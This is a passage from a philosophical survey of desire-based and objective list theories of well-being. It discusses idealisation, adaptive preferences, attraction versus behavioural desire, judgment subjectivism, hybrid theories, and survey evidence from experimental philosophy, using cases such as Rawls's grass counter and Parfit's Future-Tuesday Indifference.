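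This is a good answer to Enoch, but it does not help idealisation exclude the grass counter's desire. The grass counter knows exactly what counting is like, so if the purpose of information is to give people an accurate idea of what they want, his desire needs no correction. A theorist who kept adjusting the conditions until he gave up counting would be choosing them to get the desired result, as Enoch suspects idealisers do.

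Murphy rejects the usual reasons for moving to an idealised theory. One is that people want things because of false beliefs, but Murphy argues that the simple theory has a principled way to deal with this. The distinction between basic desires and desires for means suggests how it might. If the woman wants to marry her sweetheart only because she expects to be happy with him, the wedding by itself satisfies no basic desire. Murphy also sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Suppose a boy takes up chess because his uncle falsely tells him that his grandfather was a champion, and thirty years later he loves the game for itself. It is hard to believe that playing does him no good just because a lie led him to start.

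Idealised theories also seem to have an advantage when someone lacks a desire that she would have with more experience. Sobel imagines that he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and does not want any. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood (2020) handles a similar case about unfamiliar food without idealising. He judges each possible course of events by the desires the person would have in it. If Sobel ate the pineapple, he would want what he was tasting, so the simple theory implies that eating it would be good for him.

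Parfit had argued for judging each alternative by the desires the person would have in it. In his example, someone stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad that he did not go to a party. Had he gone to the party, he would have been just as glad that he was not at home. If we judged both evenings by the preferences he actually had, each evening would be better than the other if he chose it. Theories of actual desires give much better answers when we judge alternatives in Parfit's way, although Enoch assumed that their answers are hopelessly wrong.

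### Being able to explain a desire

Bruckner proposes a smaller departure from the simple theory. He counts a desire only if the person could, if asked, describe its object in a way that lets others understand what she sees in it. He takes this idea from Anscombe's discussion of the man who wants a saucer of mud and applies it to ordinary desires as well. A woman who watches the sunset because the colours are gorgeous benefits from watching it. If she can say only that she was brought up to do it, and cannot identify anything appealing about it, Bruckner thinks she gains nothing.

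Bruckner would treat two grass counters differently. Counting is good for the first, who says that it soothes him as a walk on the beach soothes other people, or that it makes him appreciate how much the blades differ. The second says that he "just likes" it, meaning that he feels drawn to it, and can say nothing more. Bruckner concludes that counting is not good for this man. An idealised theory would have to count his desire, because more information would not change his mind. Bruckner regards excluding the desire as an advantage of his own test.

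Saying "I like it" is sometimes enough to explain a desire. We understand a heavy-metal fan who says it because we know how people get pleasure from music. But Bruckner thinks that someone who described counting grass as sexually gratifying, or using a jackhammer as relaxing, would need to explain further. The description must also be true. A man who wants to drink powdered rhino horn because it cures sexual dysfunction fails this test, because it doesn't. Other people must be able to understand the desire, but they don't have to share it or approve of it.

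Rawls's man may enjoy counting grass without being able to say why. Suppose two counters enjoy the same afternoon in the park equally, but only one can say why he enjoys it. On Bruckner's theory, only that man benefits. Bruckner can soften this objection a little, because he would let us suggest descriptions to the other man, whose desire would count if he recognised one as right. But if the man could neither offer nor confirm a description, Bruckner would hold that he gained nothing.

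Bruckner's treatment of infants makes this harder to accept. He agrees that being fed is good for a baby who cannot explain anything, but says his theory covers only normal adults, because what is good for a creature depends on its kind. He also excludes an adult who could never explain any of her desires, yet his theory implies that an adult who can explain all her desires except one does not benefit from satisfying that one.

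Bruckner also considers why other people's understanding should matter to someone's own good. He answers that a person who describes what she sees in a thing is justifying her desire, whereas having just taken a drug could only explain it. The distinction is reasonable, but a critic may suspect that a desire has a justification only when its object is worth wanting. Bruckner denies this. A man who microwaves cats because he finds the smell of heated cat flesh interesting would pass Bruckner's test, and so would the terrorist if he said that he hated children and delighted in their fear. Bruckner accepts that their cruelty could be good for them and still morally terrible.

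The Tuesday man cannot explain why agony should matter less on a Tuesday. But Bruckner's condition only excludes desires, and the man's problem on Monday is that he lacks one. His wish to avoid pain on Wednesday makes sense, as does his wish during the Tuesday operation for the agony to stop. Bruckner also rejects concurrence, since he thinks a man who wanted fame yesterday can benefit from it today, after he has stopped wanting it. If Bruckner also gave weight to how long desires last, his theory could imply that the Tuesday operation is better for the man, as it could for Lukas.

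### Desires about one's life as a whole

Parfit thought desire theorists should count only what he called global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He argued for this with the case of the addict, whose easily satisfied cravings make her better off according to the simple theory. The injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but a craving would become very painful if she left it unsatisfied for more than an hour. Because she took the daily cravings into account in forming her global preference not to be addicted, Parfit counts that preference and ignores the cravings.

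Heathwood objects that it is unclear which preferences are global. A young person's desire to become a philosopher seems important enough to qualify, yet it is not a desire about her whole life. If a desire about part of a life can qualify, then the addict's craving for this morning's injection would too, since she could consider that injection as a whole.

Heathwood also doubts that Parfit's example is possible. Each morning, the addict gets something she strongly wants, knows she is getting it, and still wants it, yet supposedly feels no pleasure. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the addict resembles someone who looks forward to her morning coffee. She still wishes she were not addicted, but Heathwood compares this to an aversion to an innocent pleasure, left over from a severe religious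 upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if she cannot, she may as well enjoy the pleasure.

This reply works if she wants the experience of the injection. If she is only disposed to inject herself, then on Parfit's account the experience need not be pleasant, and her life would be much less like a coffee drinker's.

Parfit's other argument for global preferences concerns the length of a life. Someone could have fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love, or a life of indefinite length that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If a year of the first life is worth 100 units and a year of the second is worth 1, the second has the greater total value after 5,000 years. Parfit did not believe the longer life would be better for him. A theory that counts global preferences can give the same result, because he globally prefers the shorter one.

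Heathwood replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good at every moment. Each life seems better than its predecessor, so if "better than" is transitive, the long, drab life at the end is better than the first. By my calculation, it would take 90 steps to get from 100 units a year to about 1, and the last life would go on for roughly 6 × 10²⁸ years. Nobody can imagine a life that long, so we have some reason to distrust the feeling that it could not be better than the first. But we should be equally cautious about the judgment that doubling the length is always an improvement. Parfit's example therefore gives a little support to the critic who denies that the value of a life is just the sum of the value of its moments.

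Restricting the theory to global preferences does not exclude counting grass. Parfit described a man who wants to spend his whole life counting, which is about as global as a preference can be. The terrorist has organised his life around his campaign, so the theory includes his preference too. The Tuesday man's global preference on Monday could still favour the Tuesday operation, and the theory would exclude his desire for the agony to stop if that desire is only local.

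Another restriction would count only what a person wants for her own sake. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that a parent may want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own. The restriction would easily explain why the recovery of the stranger on the train does not benefit Parfit, who wanted it for the stranger's sake. It may also exclude the guilty man's desire to be miserable, since he hardly wants misery for his own sake. But the grass counter presumably does want to count for his own sake. The terrorist may also want to watch suffering for his own sake, and the Tuesday man certainly wants to avoid pain on Wednesday for his.

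### Where desires come from

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called wants "adaptive preferences" when they change unintentionally to fit what a person can get. He contrasted this with deliberate character planning, as when someone sets out to like what she can afford. He mainly asked whether a just society should aim to satisfy wants shaped by a lack of options, but one can also doubt whether satisfying them makes a person better off.

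In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Nussbaum concluded that people's desires are an inadequate guide to their well-being, and she relied instead on a list of things every person should be able to do and be.

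A desire theorist can explain part of what is wrong here. Suppose a woman wants to go to school with an intensity of 8, and nobody will let her. She scores −8, and if she gives up the desire, she scores 0. The simple theory implies that giving up makes her better off, which is plausible in one respect, since she no longer minds. But the theory is compatible with the claim that keeping her out of school harmed her, because she might have scored +8 if she had gone and wanted to be there. To see how badly other people have treated her, we have to compare her actual life with the one they prevented.

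This answer fails if her desires adapt completely, so that she wants her restricted life as strongly as she would have wanted an education and is equally satisfied. Heathwood describes an extreme version of such a case. A billionaire offers someone a life in a new city, with a career and friends that do not appeal to her at all. She will never see her present friends or family again, but a drug will gradually make her want everything about the new life, and she will have far fewer unfulfilled desires than she has now. Heathwood would refuse the offer, yet he believes that the new life would be better for him. He adds that refusing need not be irrational, because he rejects what Parfit called the Self-interest Theory.

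Many people will think the new life would be worse for her, and they may blame the drug. But it is difficult to turn this into a rule that excludes desires because of their origins. People don't choose most of the influences on their tastes, and many good tastes are adaptations. Someone who gives up hope of being a professional footballer and comes to love coaching children has adjusted her desires to her options, and coaching may be very good for her.

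Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such desires are perfectly rational and worth pursuing. He distinguished good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The coach can reflect on how she came to love coaching and be glad of it, whereas the fox would probably not endorse his opinion of the grapes if he admitted why he held it. This test respects people's own views of their lives. But the woman kept out of school might also endorse her situation, especially if she has learned to think education is not for women, so the test may fail in the cases that worried Nussbaum most.

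In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader also denied that a preference is suspect merely because a person formed it under bad conditions. On her account, an inappropriately adaptive preference must also be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, and there must be reason to think she might change it if she examined it and her conditions improved. Khader warned against assuming that deprived people lack autonomy or have a distorted view of their own worth. A woman who takes the smallest share of the food may want more but know that she would lose the protection of her husband's family if she demanded it. She has made a reasonable choice among bad options. Helping her would require improving those options and asking her what she wants, rather than correcting her desires.

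Khader's account explains why the footballer's case differs from those Nussbaum described, but her standard of basic flourishing does not come from the person's own desires, so a desire theorist who used it to decide which desires count would be adding an independent standard of what is good for people. Without such a standard, a rule that excludes desires because of their origins gives strange results for the grass counter. Suppose a prisoner can see only a lawn from his cell and learns to love counting the blades. It would be absurd to say that counting does him no good because he would never have taken it up if free, but that it benefits Rawls's man because he was born that way. The rule also handles cruel desires badly. It might exclude the desires of a boy whom soldiers had trained to enjoy killing, but it would count those of a man who had enjoyed it from the start.

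## Theories that require enjoyment, valuing or worth

Limiting which desires count by their origin, or by what the person knows, does not settle what it is to desire something. People can pursue things that don't appeal to them and be drawn to things they think worthless. Some philosophers therefore still hold that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her, but specify more carefully which attitude counts. Others think no attitude is enough, because what a person wants must also be worth wanting.

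### Compulsion and attraction

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw to be off. He had no wish to hear music or the news and saw nothing good in a radio being on. If wanting something is only being disposed to bring it about, he wanted the radios on. Quinn could not see how such a state gave him any reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach.

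Quinn was attacking the view that desires provide reasons. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) extends the case to welfare. People have a reason to get what is good for them, so if the man has no reason to turn on radios, doing so does not benefit him. This is a problem for the simple theory, because he isn't turning them on as a means to anything else.

Heathwood answers that "want" is ambiguous. In an example he takes from Justin Gosling, a man who has worked all morning longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and he goes to visit with a sinking heart. He can truthfully say that he did not want to visit at all. Yet he chose to go freely, so in another sense he wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. Heathwood calls this sense behavioural: to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, and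 the strength of the desire depends on what the person would choose it over. In the more ordinary sense, to want something is to find it attractive, and the desire is as strong as the attraction. Heathwood argues that only desires in this ordinary sense matter to welfare, so the radio man, who feels no attraction to turning on radios, gains nothing by doing it.

Heathwood also applies the restriction to people who are not compelled to do anything, which makes it look less contrived than if it worked only for radios. A man gives up smoking and craves cigarettes for a month. At every moment he would choose not to smoke, so a theory that measures desires by choices seems to imply that he had a good month. Suppose his craving has an intensity of 7, and the thought of not smoking appeals to him with an intensity of 1. If only attraction counts, he scores −7 + 1 = −6 while this lasts, which fits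 his own view that the month was dreadful. Quitting may still be good for him overall, because it may save him from cancer.

In another case, adapted from Fred Feldman, a woman in a museum overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She thinks that she would not want that either. She would give up almost anything else she wants that day to avoid it, but she knows there is no danger and feels nothing about it. If the strength of a desire depended on what a person would choose, the remark would have benefited her enormously by giving her a very strong desire that was already satisfied.

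The restriction also helps with Kraut's guilty man, who takes a miserable job to punish himself. Kraut agreed that the man does not want to punish himself in any ordinary sense, but thought desire theorists could not say so because they count whatever people voluntarily seek. Heathwood can now say so. If the punishment does not attract the man, his score is −12 instead of −8, and the theory no longer implies that he is better off than an equally frustrated colleague who does not hate himself. The restriction does not remove Skow's paradox, though, because being badly off might genuinely appeal to someone full of self-loathing.

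Heathwood imagines a being that plays chess very well and always tries to win, but does not enjoy winning or mind losing. He accepts his theory's strange implication that neither winning nor anything else is good for this being. This is plausible for something like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer to which he compares it. It is harder to accept for a severely depressed father who gets his children to school every morning without feeling drawn to anything. If the thought of their coming to harm still horrifies him, Heathwood can count their safety as good for him. But if his illness has dulled this feeling too, the theory implies that he gains nothing from his children's safety while he is ill.

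On Heathwood's view, someone who is attracted to a thing and believes he has it thereby takes pleasure in it. So a man who is attracted to counting grass, and knows he is counting it, must enjoy it. The joyless, compulsive counter whom Parfit's description may bring to mind is like the radio man, and Heathwood's theory implies that he gains nothing. Rawls's man delights in counting, so the theory implies that he benefits. It also implies that the terrorist benefits, since he delights in making children suffer, and this is a problem for the theory.

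### Judging something good for oneself

Dale Dorsey thinks a person can feel attracted to something and still be alienated from it. A recovering addict may feel strongly drawn to a drug he does not value, and Dorsey finds it alienating to say that taking it is good for the addict. In *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012), Dorsey argued that a person's good depends on what she values, and that valuing something, in the sense relevant to welfare, is believing it is good for oneself.

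Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, sets out Dorsey's theory before criticising it. On this theory, something is good for a person if and only if she would believe it is good for her were her beliefs about her own good coherent and had she fully considered what the thing is like. The first condition deals with someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for him but that the activities it consists of are not. The second deals with someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for him only because he expects it to bring him fame and fortune.

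These conditions resemble the idealisation that Enoch questioned. But as Kelley explains, Dorsey uses them to find out what a person actually values, not to replace those values with better ones. The man who expects fame does not value philosophy as it really is. This is a reasonable answer to Enoch if the beliefs a person would have after full consideration show what he values now rather than what he would come to value.

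Dorsey's theory also handles the stranger on the train. Dorsey distinguishes how he might value the healing of a stranger's broken leg from how he values being a philosopher. He believes that only the second is good for him. Parfit wants the stranger to recover but presumably does not believe that the recovery would benefit Parfit, so the theory does not count it as a benefit to him.

A common worry is that the theory is circular, and Bruckner is not sure that Dorsey avoids this. Suppose counting is good for a man because he believes it is. He then seems to believe that counting has a property which it has only because he believes it does. A man who wonders whether counting is good for him would want to look to the activity for an answer, but on this theory the answer depends on what he decides.

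Kelley objects that some people lack the required beliefs. Felicity, a philosophy professor, becomes convinced in a graduate seminar that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, children who love her, good friends and a successful career, and she dies painlessly at eighty-five. Mallory reaches the same conclusion in a similar seminar, but her captors torture her daily in a secret prison until she dies. The theory implies that Felicity gains nothing after her seminar and that Mallory loses nothing after hers, so the rest of Felicity's life is no better for her than the rest of Mallory's is for Mallory. Kelley points out that nobody choosing between these futures for her own sake would be indifferent.

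Goldman (2022), in *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare*, replies to this kind of counterexample that prototypical desires have several components, including judgments about one's welfare. If so, Dorsey and the desire theorists disagree less than they appear to. It is not obvious how much this helps Dorsey with Felicity, who has given up such judgments but seems to want and enjoy her life as much as anyone.

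Henry, who dutifully mastered a textbook on insects, raises the opposite problem. If he believes on reflection that his knowledge is good for him, Dorsey's theory implies that it is, even though he feels no enthusiasm for it at all. A belief can apparently meet the resonance requirement without any of the engagement that made the requirement attractive.

Rawls's grass counter passes Dorsey's test if he believes that counting is good for him. But he is intelligent and might believe that he is wasting his life. In that case Dorsey's theory implies that he gains nothing from counting, however much he delights in it, whereas Heathwood's implies that he still benefits just as much. Heathwood seems right about this man, for the same reason that Felicity seems to benefit from her marriage. Both theories allow that a terrorist benefits from his campaign if he delights in it and believes it is good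 for him.

### Fulfilling one's values over time

Valerie Tiberius's *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) combines these attitudes. On her account, people fully value something when their emotions, desires and judgments about it fit together in a fairly stable pattern. A woman who values music in this way is moved by it, wants to play, and thinks it is worth her time. Her life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her values over time, so long as they suit her. Roughly, values suit her if they fit her emotional nature, she can endorse them on reflection, and she can pursue them together.

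Neither the radio man's disposition nor the recovering addict's craving is part of such a pattern. Henry has the right belief but none of the feeling. Tiberius can also naturally explain why it matters whether a person's aims conflict. Suppose a surgeon values both her work and her young children. If she operates every night for a month, she may satisfy her strongest desires, but she could not live like that for years without failing at something she cares about.

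The emphasis on time also helps with Future-Tuesday Indifference. The man minds pain during every Tuesday, so a plan that ignores Tuesdays goes against a concern he has every week. Dorsey could reach the same verdict differently. Parfit's man does not care on Monday about Tuesday's agony, but he might still believe that it will be bad for him, and on Dorsey's theory that belief is enough. If the man denies even this, Dorsey would have to find some incoherence between his Monday and Tuesday beliefs.

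Tiberius's theory is less clear about people whose emotions, desires and judgments never agree. The grass counter who thinks he is wasting his life has the emotions and desires but not the judgment, and so does Felicity. We could say that they partly value their activities and partly benefit from them. But it is hard to believe that Felicity would have been significantly better off if she had skipped her seminar.

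A grass counter who loves counting, organises his days around it and is proud of it has everything Tiberius's theory requires. So does a person with cruel values, if those values fit his character and do not conflict with one another. Most cruel people's values probably do conflict, because cruelty tends to destroy the friendship and respect they also want. But Feldman's terrorist wants above all to see children suffer, and we can imagine that he values nothing his campaign would damage. A theory that lets his own attitudes decide what is good for him has to count his success as good for him, because he has all the attitudes towards it that other people have towards their successes.

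### Icicles and things worth loving

Richard Kraut drew a more radical conclusion from such cases. In *Desire and the Human Good* (1994), he considered a man whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Kraut said we fail to see why this is worth the man's while, and that desire theories are "too accepting of desires as they stand". David Brink makes a similar complaint using a person devoted to collecting lint. Kraut suggested that a good life has at least three requirements: a person must love something, it must be worth loving, and she must be related to it in the right way.

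The icicle case does not obviously support this conclusion. Knocking down icicles is fun, and someone who smashes a row of them on his way home surely benefits a little. The man in the example seems pathetic only because he has made a project of it. "Worth his while" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the man benefits or that the project deserves his effort. A desire theorist can agree that the project does not deserve the effort by any standard of excellence and still think the man benefits from carrying it out.

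Parfit considered a similar position after comparing two objections. Many people cannot believe that a life of counting grass is best for the counter, however much he wants it. Many also cannot believe that knowledge, rational activity and awareness of beauty would be good for someone who did not enjoy them and had, in Parfit's words, "not the slightest desire that they continue". He suggested that each side in the debate might have seen only half the truth. Perhaps what is good for a person is to be engaged in worthwhile activities and to want strongly to be engaged in them. Parfit did not commit himself to this hybrid theory, though Heathwood suspects that he found it the most attractive.

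In its strictest form, a hybrid theory implies that the grass counter gains nothing, because he has the right attitude but its object is not worth wanting. Critics of desire theories want this result, but it is severe for Rawls's man, who cannot enjoy anything else. If a park keeper banned him from the lawns, the theory would imply that he lost nothing good. A hybrid theorist could say that his misery afterwards would be bad for him, but she would then need a separate account of what is bad for people. If misery about something worthless harms him, it is natural to ask why delight in something worthless does not benefit him.

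The value missing from the grass counter's life may also be something other than welfare. Susan Wolf (2010) holds that a life is meaningful when a person is attracted to things that are objectively attractive. Her theory has the same two parts as Parfit's suggestion but is about meaning. A desire theorist could accept it and say that the grass counter's life is good for him but meaningless. This diagnosis seems more specific than Heathwood's claim that the life lacks excellence, since we can admire the counter's accuracy and stamina and still find his life meaningless.

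### Weighing satisfactions by worth

On a less severe hybrid theory, worth comes in degrees. If a person is attracted to something with intensity *i*, and its worth is *w*, getting it adds *i* × *w* to her welfare. If counting grass has a worth of 0.1 and playing the cello has a worth of 1, a delight of intensity 8 adds 0.8 to the grass counter's welfare and 8 to the cellist's. The grass counter's life can be good for him, but he would need ten times the delight to do as well as the cellist.

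*On the Objectivity of Welfare* (Sarch 2009) examines theories of this kind, some of which adjust enjoyment and others the satisfaction of desires. Sarch finds adjusted-enjoyment theories in Parfit, Stephen Darwall, Robert Adams and Feldman, and considers Feldman's the best developed. On Feldman's theory, the value of taking pleasure in something depends partly on how much that thing deserves to be enjoyed.

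Sarch rejects both kinds of theory. If only enjoyment counts, however we adjust it, then a life without pleasure or pain has no value for the person who lives it. He thinks such a life could have some value for her if it was especially successful. If only the satisfaction of worthwhile desires counts, then a life without worthwhile success has no value for the person, but he thinks it could be good for her if it was very pleasant. He makes this second objection even though he agrees with the critics that some part of welfare does not depend on a person's attitudes.

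Sarch therefore proposes that happiness and success both contribute to welfare, using a formula that can discount or inflate their contributions. He can then count the grass counter's delight without treating his life as equal to that of a happy and successful mathematician. But applying this formula requires more facts than any desire theorist needs. We must know how much happiness a given amount of success is worth, and whether this changes when a person has a lot of one and little of the other.

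Cruel desires raise the question of whether weights can be negative. If the suffering of children has a worth of zero, the terrorist gains nothing by causing it, though he may benefit from his health and his freedom. If its worth is −0.5, his delight of intensity 10 contributes −5, and enjoying the suffering more would make him even worse off. It is then hard to explain why his delight adds to our sense of injustice, though the result may seem fitting. Heathwood's argument about justice is therefore a good reason for anyone who weights satisfactions not to make the weights negative.

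### Who decides what is worthwhile

A theorist who requires worth has to explain what makes something worth wanting. Stamp collecting is a good test, because few people think that collectors gain nothing from it. Many of the things that might make it worthwhile could also be found in counting grass. A man who counted grass in many parks could learn about soils and species, much as collectors learn about history and printing. Lawns may be as beautiful as stamps, and counters could have clubs and friends too if enough people took up the hobby. Collecting well takes more skill and judgment than counting grass, so perhaps the difference lies in complexity. That would fit Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, but Rawls used the principle to predict what people enjoy, and here it would have to show what is good for people who enjoy something else. Requiring complexity would also count against lying on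 a beach, which is even simpler than counting grass.

Answering that stamp collecting has a long tradition and many admirers only replaces the person's own attitudes with other people's, and it is hard to see why their tastes should affect what is good for him. Bruckner's condition, that other people must be able to understand what a person sees in his activity, avoids this difficulty because it does not require them to approve. A hybrid theorist who wants a stricter condition needs a standard of worth that does not depend on what anyone likes.

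Adams had such a standard. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he held that well-being consists mainly in enjoying what is excellent, and that things are excellent by resembling God. This explains where worth comes from, but atheists cannot accept it, and Sarch thinks Adams's account of excellence has serious problems. Other hybrid theorists may say that we find out what is worthwhile by careful reflection, and that nobody decides it, just as nobody decides whether an argument is valid. This position is coherent, but it would be more convincing if careful people agreed about more activities.

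Worth may also depend on circumstances that have nothing to do with the person. Wolf mentions a desire to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*, which seems worthless because anyone can buy the book. But before printing, a scribe who loved copying books was doing something useful and important. If he lived to see printed books replace his own and went on copying with the same delight, his work would lose much of its point. A hybrid theory that measures worth by usefulness implies that his days would then be much less good for him, even if he noticed no difference. Some people will accept this, especially if he wanted to be useful, but it is hard to see what he would have lost if he only ever wanted to copy.

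### Three lives compared

An objective list theory does not require a favourable attitude. Parfit suggested that the list might include knowledge, the awareness of beauty, being morally good, using one's reason, developing one's abilities, and having children and raising them well. Pleasure may also be on the list. Richard Arneson and Eden Lin have defended pluralist theories on which desire satisfaction is one good among several.

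To see how these theories differ, suppose three people each spend a year on one activity. The first counts blades of grass and delights in it with an intensity of 8. The second, a bored scholar, studies Byzantine coins for a salary. The work does not appeal to her, and all year she wishes, with an intensity of 2, that she were walking in the hills. The third, a delighted scholar, does the same research and loves it with an intensity of 8. Suppose also that counting grass has a worth of 0, and that the research and walking in the hills each have a worth of 1. On an objective list, the knowledge gained from a year of research is worth 6 units. The final row of the table adds enjoyment to the list and subtracts the bored scholar's frustration.

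| Theory | Delighted counter | Bored scholar | Delighted scholar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Desire theory, counting only attraction | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| Hybrid theory | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Objective list with knowledge only | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Objective list with knowledge and enjoyment | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The desire theory ranks the counter equal to the delighted scholar, which most critics find hard to accept. The other three theories rank the delighted scholar above him, but they disagree about the counter and the bored scholar. The hybrid theory ranks the counter higher, because he gains nothing while her frustration counts against her. The list with knowledge only ranks her higher by 6. The mixed list ranks him higher by 4, but if his delight had an intensity of only 3, she would rank higher.

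In Parfit's version of the case, the man turns down a career in mathematics. If he would not enjoy mathematics, his choice is between being the delighted counter and being something like the bored scholar. The hybrid theory that Parfit found promising then does not imply that the man should choose mathematics for his own sake. A critic who wants that result needs an objective list theory on which achievement or knowledge benefits people who do not care about it. The hybrid theory supports a weaker criticism, that the man would be better off if he could love mathematics as much as he loves counting. Rawls could agree with this if the man's tastes were open to change.

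The mixed list also easily explains why the parent would choose the cello for her daughter even at a lower margin of satisfaction. If playing music is itself worth 30 units on the list and counting grass is worth none, a cellist whose satisfactions exceed her frustrations by 80 has a total of 110, while a grass counter with a margin of 100 has a total of 100. The parent is then choosing the better life for her daughter, which is probably how she would describe her choice.

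### Benefits that leave a person cold

The main objection to objective lists is that they count the bored scholar's knowledge as good for her, although she has no interest in it and never will. Both lists in the table do this, and the mixed list differs only in subtracting something for her frustration. If resonance is correct, her knowledge should add 0 units instead of 6.

Philosophers have found the resonance requirement intuitively compelling but hard to argue for. Dorsey accepts it, but in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?* (2017) he says that we have surprisingly little reason to believe it, and tries to supply a better argument. Connie Rosati has offered five arguments for a version of it, all of which Sarch rejects as unsound. An objective list theorist could therefore deny that resonance is required for every good. But Henry's case would still be a problem for the theorist, because most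 people judge, without first accepting a general principle, that he gains nothing from knowing about insects.

Hybrid theories avoid this problem because they count knowledge only when a person cares about it. Heathwood still doubts that they do justice to the thought behind resonance. One reason for doubt is that a person can be alienated by being told that something does not benefit her, just as she can by being told that it does. Henry would find it strange to hear that he benefits from something he does not care about, and the delighted counter would find it equally strange to hear that he gains nothing from what he loves most.

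In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), Guy Fletcher proposed a list of six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He argued that nobody can have these goods without some favourable attitude. For example, a person cannot be someone's friend without caring about him, or achieve something, in Fletcher's sense, without having aimed at it. Knowledge is not on the list, so the theory need not imply that Henry benefits from his textbook.

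This is an attractive answer, but it leaves the theory with much less basis for saying that the grass counter's life goes badly. He has pleasure and probably happiness, and he may have self-respect. If he sets out to count every blade in a large park and succeeds, Fletcher would need a standard of worth to deny that this is an achievement. The counter lacks friends, and on Fletcher's theory he would be better off with some. But Rawls stipulated that he can enjoy nothing except counting, and if this means he could not come to care about anyone, he could not have the good of friendship.

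## What surveys and patient interviews show

Many arguments about well-being depend on judgments about imagined people, and philosophers have usually relied on their own judgments and those of their colleagues. Experimental philosophers instead survey large numbers of people about such cases and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* entry, use the results to support, undermine or revise philosophical theories. Some of the main surveys about well-being and happiness describe happy people who achieve little, and others describe happy people who do terrible things, but none includes a man who counts grass or one who ignores future Tuesdays.

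### Happy people who achieve little

Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, report two experiments that asked directly about welfare. The first had 1,253 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. Across the stories, the researchers varied how happy he was, how successful he was, or whether he had wanted his career, and tried to keep the other two constant. Participants then answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were as follows.

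| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Having wanted the career | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

The unsuccessful painter is the character most like the grass counter. He does not care about recognition and "has a very happy life, doing exactly what he wants", but hardly anyone knows his paintings and those who do think poorly of them. Across the painter, investor and footballer stories, the unsuccessful Richards averaged 5.42, well above the midpoint of 4, and the successful ones averaged 6.71. In the stories, both groups were equally happy and had the same desire for their work, so the simple desire theory seems to imply that their lives went equally well.

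This is some evidence against Heathwood's explanation of why the grass counter bothers us. If people were only noticing a lack of excellence, and kept excellence separate from welfare, Richard's success should not have affected their answers about how well his life went for him. But the evidence is weak. The unsuccessful painter also has to support himself by other means, so he presumably has less time to paint. Readers may have imagined that the famous painter was happier, regardless of how the story described him. Painting badly is also much less strange than counting grass.

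The bottom row of the table is hard for both desire theorists and hedonists to explain. Richard's rating was about a point higher when he had always wanted his career than when he had no real desire for any career, which is a difficulty for hedonists if Richard was equally happy in both stories. But his rating was no lower when he had wanted a different career, such as being an athlete instead of a painter. Participants apparently did not count a frustrated ambition as a loss, as the simple desire theory does. A desire theorist might answer that a man who is happy as a painter has probably come to want to paint.

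For their second experiment, Bronsteen and colleagues recruited 1,128 people and used stories in which the theories conflict. In one story, Jenny is happy teaching ballet in a small town, though she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is a famous ballerina in Paris and is miserable, but would still choose that life over any other. Other stories described a doctor and a chief executive. On average, participants rated the happy people who lacked what they wanted at 5.57 and the unhappy people who had it at 3.71. When happiness conflicted with success, they rated the happy but unsuccessful people at 5.02 and the successful but unhappy people at 3.89.

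Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people think happiness, getting what one wants and success all matter to welfare, and that happiness matters most. They admit that they cannot be sure the happy version of their character, Jenny, is as happy as the other version is satisfied. They therefore rely more on an analysis of how well each participant's ratings of Jenny's happiness, satisfaction and success predicted their rating of her life. Where happiness conflicted with preferences, the standardised weights were 0.66 for happiness, 0.18 for success and 0.09 for satisfaction.

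These results are less damaging to Heathwood's theory than they seem, because it could be consistent with the participants' judgments. The miserable ballerina feels bad from morning to night, does not enjoy her work and feels pressure to impress people at parties. Heathwood would count these as frustrated desires and say that little in her day attracts her. The happy teacher gets many things she wants, since she enjoys her students and goes bowling with her friends. A theory that counted only Parfit's global preferences would rank the ballerina's life higher, because she has the life she prefers as a whole.

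Bronsteen and colleagues also mention the "James Dean effect", named after the film star who died young. People rate a life that ends abruptly while going very well above one that continues for some mildly good years. On the simple theory, those years would add to the total, so this finding supports critics who deny that a good life is a sum of good moments. It may also show that people judge a life story differently from years they would have to live themselves, since few would turn down five more mildly pleasant years so that their life ended at a high point.

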